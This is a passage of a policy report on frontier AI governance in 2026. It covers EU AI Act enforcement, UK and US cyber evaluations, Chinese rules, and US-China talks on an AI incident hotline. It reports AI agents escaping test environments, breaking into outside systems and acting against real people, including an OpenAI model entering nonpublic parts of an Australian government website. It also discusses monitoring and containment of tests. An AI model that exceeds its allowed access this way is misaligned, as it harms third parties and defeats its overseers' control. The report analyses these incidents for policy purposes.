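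By May, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had beaten even the faster trend. Mythos took over the institute's simulated company network in six of ten attempts, up from three in April, and completed a previously unsolved attack on an industrial control system in three of ten, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). The two models did so well on the longest tasks that the institute was running out of tasks hard enough to measure them. The institute didn't know whether the jump was a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

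The institute later found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If ability doubles every 4.7 months, a model that is four to seven months behind can complete tasks roughly a third to just over half as long as those the leading model can complete. That difference is significant, but defenders who get a new American model still have only a few months before anyone can download one with similar hacking ability.

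Testing can also stop because of the tester's own mistakes. The AI Security Institute paused its riskiest hacking tests after its agents acted against real people during an evaluation. Before resuming most of its work around October 1, it tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

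Rivalry seems to have pushed British policy toward both national security and lighter rules. The Labour Party won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed a bill, partly to align with the Trump administration. Britain depends on American companies for access to their models, so it has a strong reason not to offend the US government, whatever it thinks about China.

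### The EU's duties on frontier models

The EU AI Act puts legal duties on anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, including American and Chinese companies. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the main American bills. Article 55 requires developers of these models to assess and reduce severe risks, document their safety tests and report serious incidents.

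The developer does most of this work and doesn't need a license to release a model. The EU AI Office can ask for the developer's documents afterward. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also been able to evaluate models itself and restrict their sale, The Next Web reported that month. The Commission can fine a company 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with annual sales of €50 billion could owe €1.5 billion.

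Europe has relaxed other parts of its plan, citing competitiveness. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. It said companies needed simpler rules and that the technical standards they were supposed to follow weren't ready. But it did not propose delaying enforcement of the duties on frontier models.

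Pressure for lighter rules therefore affected the duties on ordinary European businesses more than the duties that fall mainly on a few American and Chinese developers. European officials worried about falling behind, but delaying the frontier rules would have done little for most European companies, which buy these models instead of building them.

### The planned cases against Anthropic and OpenAI

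The Commission may soon use its new powers against Anthropic and OpenAI, two American companies whose models broke into outside systems during tests. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that EU technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen met a panel of scientific experts on October 9, and that on their advice the AI Office asked both companies about their security, outside evaluations and monitoring. It also asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected European organizations, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. The AI Office received their answers on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents*.

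Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December, or perhaps January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials had asked for information and were studying the replies. No one has yet decided that either company broke the law.

The legal dispute is about whether the AI Act covers models still in development. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think this means it doesn't cover these models. A Commission official told reporters that the EU would not apply its rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model left its test environment and affected the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face.

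That interpretation makes practical sense, because an attack does the same harm to a company whether or not it was part of someone's research. It has weaker support in the law, since breaking into another company's computers doesn't put a model on the market. The Commission may have a better argument in Article 55, which covers risks from a model's development as well as its use. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The companies could answer that the duty to assess those risks doesn't begin until they sell the model.

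If the companies win, European law will have little control over the stage when the worst known incidents of 2026 took place, whereas a win for the Commission would make developers answer to European officials for experiments they run in California. Both companies have signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, and so have promised to report incidents and correct problems. Those promises may give the Commission some influence even if a court reads the Act narrowly.

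President Trump has repeatedly accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Washington's objections could lead to a trade dispute. Rivalry with the United States may therefore threaten European enforcement more than rivalry with China does. A heavy fine could also discourage other companies from disclosing what happens, since these two companies attracted attention partly because they did so.

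### Does China regulate AI?

China has AI rules, as the 1,245 filings show, though American opponents of oversight, including President Trump, sometimes talk as if it had none. Chinese companies have less legal freedom than American companies to launch public chatbots, and the Chinese regulator has powers that the White House expressly ruled out for the U.S. release review.

The claim is closer to the truth on severe risks. Sheehan and Singer concluded in 2025 that China gave more weight to development than to risk, in both its leaders' statements and their actions. Control of political content had driven its binding rules. CAISI's tests fit this account, since GLM-5.2 had inconsistent safeguards against misuse even though its developer works under these rules.

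Some American critics want a mandatory test before release and a government that can stop a dangerous model. China's system is similar in form, but its regulator uses that power mainly on content that most of those critics would not want the government to regulate. Carvao supports narrow pre-deployment testing in the United States but warns that without clear limits, a safety review could gradually become a licensing regime.

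Chinese companies have stayed close behind American ones under compulsory checks, so a mandatory review evidently doesn't have to stop a country from competing. However, a Chinese review that covered hacking or biological risks might be slower, because thorough tests for those take experts and time, while a company can run thousands of content questions automatically.

Chinese officials recently announced plans for a law covering AI's whole life cycle, Thorbecke reports. She argues that the Communist Party has its own reason to keep AI under human control, since it would otherwise lose control of the technology itself. If the law required tests for severe risks, it would greatly weaken American opponents' argument that testing would restrain only the United States.

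## Can the United States and China cooperate on testing while they compete?

The United States and China have agreed to talk regularly about AI and to warn each other of serious accidents. The warning system was not yet working in mid-November 2026, and by early December neither country had announced an exchange of testing methods. Rivals can probably cooperate on warnings and on some kinds of testing, because each is safer if the other is careful. A limit on training would be much harder to agree on, because neither government could tell whether the other was obeying it.

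### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments first held official talks on AI risk in Geneva on May 14, 2024, and each published its own account. American officials raised concerns about misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", and wanted to keep lines of communication open, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). The Chinese side wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for global AI rules and objected to American restrictions on its industry, according to CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). Neither government promised much beyond further communication.

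That November in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Biden's national security adviser said the two countries had never made such a statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). But it was not a formal agreement, as MacCarthy and Schonander point out in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). Each country already thought the policy was wise and would have followed it whatever the other did. They negotiated only when and where to announce it.

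The official talks then lapsed for two years. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to restart them during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Chinese announcement included no agenda. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, said the aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists. He expected talks within four to eight weeks, according to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

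They took four months. On September 20 Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York for 12 hours, mostly to prepare for Xi's visit to Washington. Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit* reported that Bessent said they wanted an "incident line" and would next work out procedures for dangers such as uncontrollable AI agents. The Chinese account, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has only one sentence about AI.

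At the Washington summit that week, the two presidents approved a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a meeting due by November. The American version, reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), closely matches the Chinese version in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (Xinhua, 2026). These are the clearest commitments both governments have put in writing. Neither text specifies which incidents count, who would answer a call, or what should happen afterward.

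Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed humans should "always be involved" in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the same interview, he also described the agreement as covering only "major" military operations. Only this narrower version would let software shoot down a missile to defend a ship without a person taking part.

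No written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so the written record does not show which version the presidents meant. In China's account, as summarized in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but the summary does not mention military decisions. Trump also promised "joint guardrails". When asked in Shenzhen what minimal safeguards would involve, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

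### The planned exchange on testing

On November 10 Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that China had not publicly listed such an exchange among the dialogue's subjects.

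There is no public evidence that the exchange took place, though experts may have compared methods in private. Trump's trip produced mostly agreements to keep talking, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The presidents expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

Trump's comments in September make sharing with China unlikely. The day after Xi's visit ended, Trump said China wanted to stop American progress and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He put the American lead at a year or more, about twice what most measurements show. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also quotes him as saying the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

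Trump's refusal and Bessent's plan are compatible if the governments share methods for testing models but not the models themselves. Whether Trump would accept that depends on how much the test methods reveal.

### What each kind of sharing would reveal

| Item shared | What the recipient gains | What the sender might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notice | Time to limit the damage | A failure, and perhaps the software flaw behind it |
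| Test method | Better tests of its own models | Which abilities the sender fears, and how to train a model to pass |
| Test result | Warning of what models will soon be able to do | The true size of the sender's lead |
| Safety technique | Models that are harder to misuse | How to get around the technique |
| Access to a model | A chance to test it directly | The model's abilities, and answers to train on |

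Some test methods are already public. China publishes the rules for its question banks, and CAISI has described how it compares models. The United States is unlikely to share its classified hacking tests, but it could explain how to keep a test isolated from the internet. Setup errors helped several American models reach outside systems in 2026, and a rival would learn almost nothing about the model being tested from a guide to preventing such errors.

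Test results are harder to trade fairly, because American testers can download nearly all the leading Chinese models without permission, while China can't get the most restricted American ones. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Anthropic's Dario Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. In an exchange of results, China would therefore learn about models it can't examine, while the United States would learn mostly about models it already has.

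The United States could still gain by telling Chinese developers about the faults it finds in their models. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 never refused when asked to build attacks on web browsers. If its developer, Z.ai, fixed that in its next model, Americans would be safer too. The benefit would be limited because users could remove the new safeguards, but the United States would give up very little to get it.

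Sharing safety techniques with China can reveal sensitive information. The U.S. nuclear weapons agency helped Anthropic build its filter for dangerous nuclear questions, and other American developers are learning the method through an industry group, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. A general description of such a filter might be safe to share, but the full details could show which information American weapons experts consider most useful to a bomb maker. Better safety techniques can also make a model more reliable and easier to sell, so sharing them could help a competitor.

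Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanging incident reports, evaluation methods and red-teaming techniques, but writes that China would not accept rules "defined unilaterally by the US", according to aisafetychina. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* reported that the technology analyst Paul Triolo expected the two sides to use the talks to try to agree on basic terms such as "frontier model". Even that modest step would help, because governments that test different kinds of model can't easily compare their findings.

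### A warning about an escaped agent

In June 2026, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered nonpublic parts of an Australian government website for health statistics, according to EconoTimes. Australia is an American ally, but the next such agent could get out of an American company's test and break into a Chinese ministry.

The company would first have to notice the incident and tell the U.S. government. California's law allows 15 days to report a serious incident, during which an agent can do a great deal of damage, and the report goes to the state, not the federal government.

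Someone in Washington would then have to call someone in Beijing. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), which cites Reuters, the emergency mechanism was not operating in mid-November, and the two sides relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. So Bessent would probably call He, a fellow economic official, and each would have to find his own technical experts while the agent was still active. It would be better to name emergency contacts in the relevant agencies now, as Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, proposes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*.

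A useful warning would list the internet addresses the agent is using, the systems it has entered, when it began, and whether the company has shut it down. Chinese defenders would not need the model's weights or an account of its training. They would want to know which software flaw the agent used so they could fix it, but Chinese hackers could use the same information against American computers that still had the flaw.

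Either government could also abuse the system. It could attack deliberately and blame an escaped agent, admit to only some of the break-ins, or send a false alarm to see which computers the other side rushed to protect.

The recipient can check part of the sender's account. Its own records should show activity from the listed addresses, and the attack should stop when the sender claims to have stopped it. A warning is also more believable if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything. But computer records can't prove that nobody intended the attack, so the recipient would still have to judge the sender's honesty. A reputation for honesty takes time to build, which is a reason to start using the channel for small incidents.

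Staying silent about a malfunction could be more dangerous than sending an imperfect warning. Xiao fears that a government with little time and little trust would mistake the malfunction for an attack and retaliate. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries still lack shared criteria for when to send a warning. One workable rule would be to report any unauthorized entry into a computer in the other country, since both sides could check whether it had happened.

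### How would anyone check a limit on training?

None of the published texts limits how either country trains AI. To set a limit, the two governments would first have to define it, for example as 10²⁶ operations per model, the threshold in several American bills. To check compliance, inspectors would have to know where every large group of chips was and what each was computing, and be confident that none was hidden.

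The largest data centers are hard to hide because they use so much electricity, but a smaller one can do the same work more slowly. A cluster of 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second could perform 10¹⁹ per second in total, a tenth of the size that Biden's reporting rule covered. At that theoretical maximum speed, it would reach the limit in about four months. Real training is slower, but even at a third of the maximum speed it would take less than a year. If the limit lasted longer, an even smaller hidden cluster could break it.

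Inspectors could try to count chips where they are made, since one Taiwanese company makes almost all the leading ones. They would also have to count chips made in China and chips smuggled into the country. American export controls make this harder by giving Chinese companies a reason to hide chips they aren't supposed to have.

Even a complete count of the chips would not show how they were being used, because the same hardware can train a model or answer customers' questions. Inspectors would need records that the owner couldn't forge and that didn't expose the model's weights or customers' data. They would also have to watch for developers who stayed under the limit and compensated by copying another model's answers.

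Testing released models would give some evidence, because a sudden jump in ability would look suspicious, but such tests would reveal nothing about a model that a company or an army kept for itself.

Most of what verification requires doesn't exist yet. The two countries have no agreed limit, no inspectors with a right to enter data centers, and no agreed response to cheating. The AI company employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" wanted new tools for pacing AI, which suggests they found the existing ones inadequate. Even though Anthropic is a willing participant, outsiders can't confirm that it has delayed its own training run.

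The military understanding has the same problem. Neither government has explained how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). An observer who sees a missile launch can't tell whether a person approved it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. The software would then be making the decision, even with a person formally involved.

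The 2024 statement by the United States and China that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons can survive without inspections, because neither president would want to hand that decision to a machine. But a country that secretly broke a limit on AI training might gain the lead, so each side would want proof that the other was complying.

### Is self-interest enough?

Several experts think the two countries can cooperate without trusting each other. In the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue that the United States can benefit from cooperation without sharing its frontier models or slowing down. An attack by an AI agent could spread through software that both countries use, so each has a selfish reason to help contain it. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Edelman, who has taken part in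 unofficial talks between the two countries, describes the official dialogue as being in both countries' interest.

MacCarthy and Schonander propose that each side share what it has learned and then act for its own reasons, without expecting concessions in return. They describe this approach as "parallel," a word they borrow from Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment. Neither side would have to check on the other, because they would have made no promises.

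This reasoning better explains why a country would want to receive warnings than why it would send them. Zhang and Du accept that disclosing a failure hurts whoever discloses it and may expose weaknesses to attackers. A government might still send warnings if it expected to receive about as many in return, but this would require some trust in the other side.

Nothing in the texts would delay an American model, so they give little support to Trump's suspicion that China wants talks in order to slow the country in the lead. But some supporters of the dialogue want limits. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, hopes for agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, to a lesser extent, America's. MacCarthy and Schonander object that this would turn a technical exchange into arms control before the two sides trusted each other enough for it.

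China has its own reasons to suspect that safety talks are meant to hold it back. In Geneva, it complained about American restrictions, and MacCarthy and Schonander expect it to see any pressure on its open-weight models as an indirect attack on its competitiveness. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department issued new limits on Chinese companies' access to rented chips. Two Chinese ministries objected, but Xi still met Trump and called for cooperation on AI safety.

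According to Asia Society, a more practical obstacle is that neither government has a single body with both the knowledge to test frontier models and the authority to act on the results. In the United States, CAISI has the knowledge but not the authority. The NSA has more power, but a spy agency is an awkward choice for talks with China. The Treasury leads those talks with a small staff and little background in AI. In China, many ministries and agencies have a stake in AI, but none is clearly in charge of judging the risks of frontier models.

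Accounts differ on what went wrong with the U.S.-China AI talks in Geneva. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the United States sent technical experts while China sent political officials, and the discussion drifted toward trade. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* similarly says that China treated the talks as part of stabilizing the whole relationship, while the United States treated them as a specialized discussion of risk. Asia Society instead says the channel collapsed mainly because it relied on diplomats and White House staff, with no technical agency to carry on after the 2024 election.

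The American side is not much more stable now. CAISI's leadership has changed repeatedly, and Trump replaced the national cyber director in November, according to KJZZ. An official who agrees on a warning procedure with a Chinese counterpart could be gone before anyone uses it.

Asia Society expects the two countries to need at least one or two years to build a working system. It suggests that biological and nuclear risks may be the easiest place to start, since neither government wants terrorists to get biological or nuclear weapons. Hacking is more sensitive because of Chinese operations against American infrastructure and the dispute over copied models. But the incident channel would be most useful for hacking, where the two governments trust each other least, because an escaped agent is a hacking problem.
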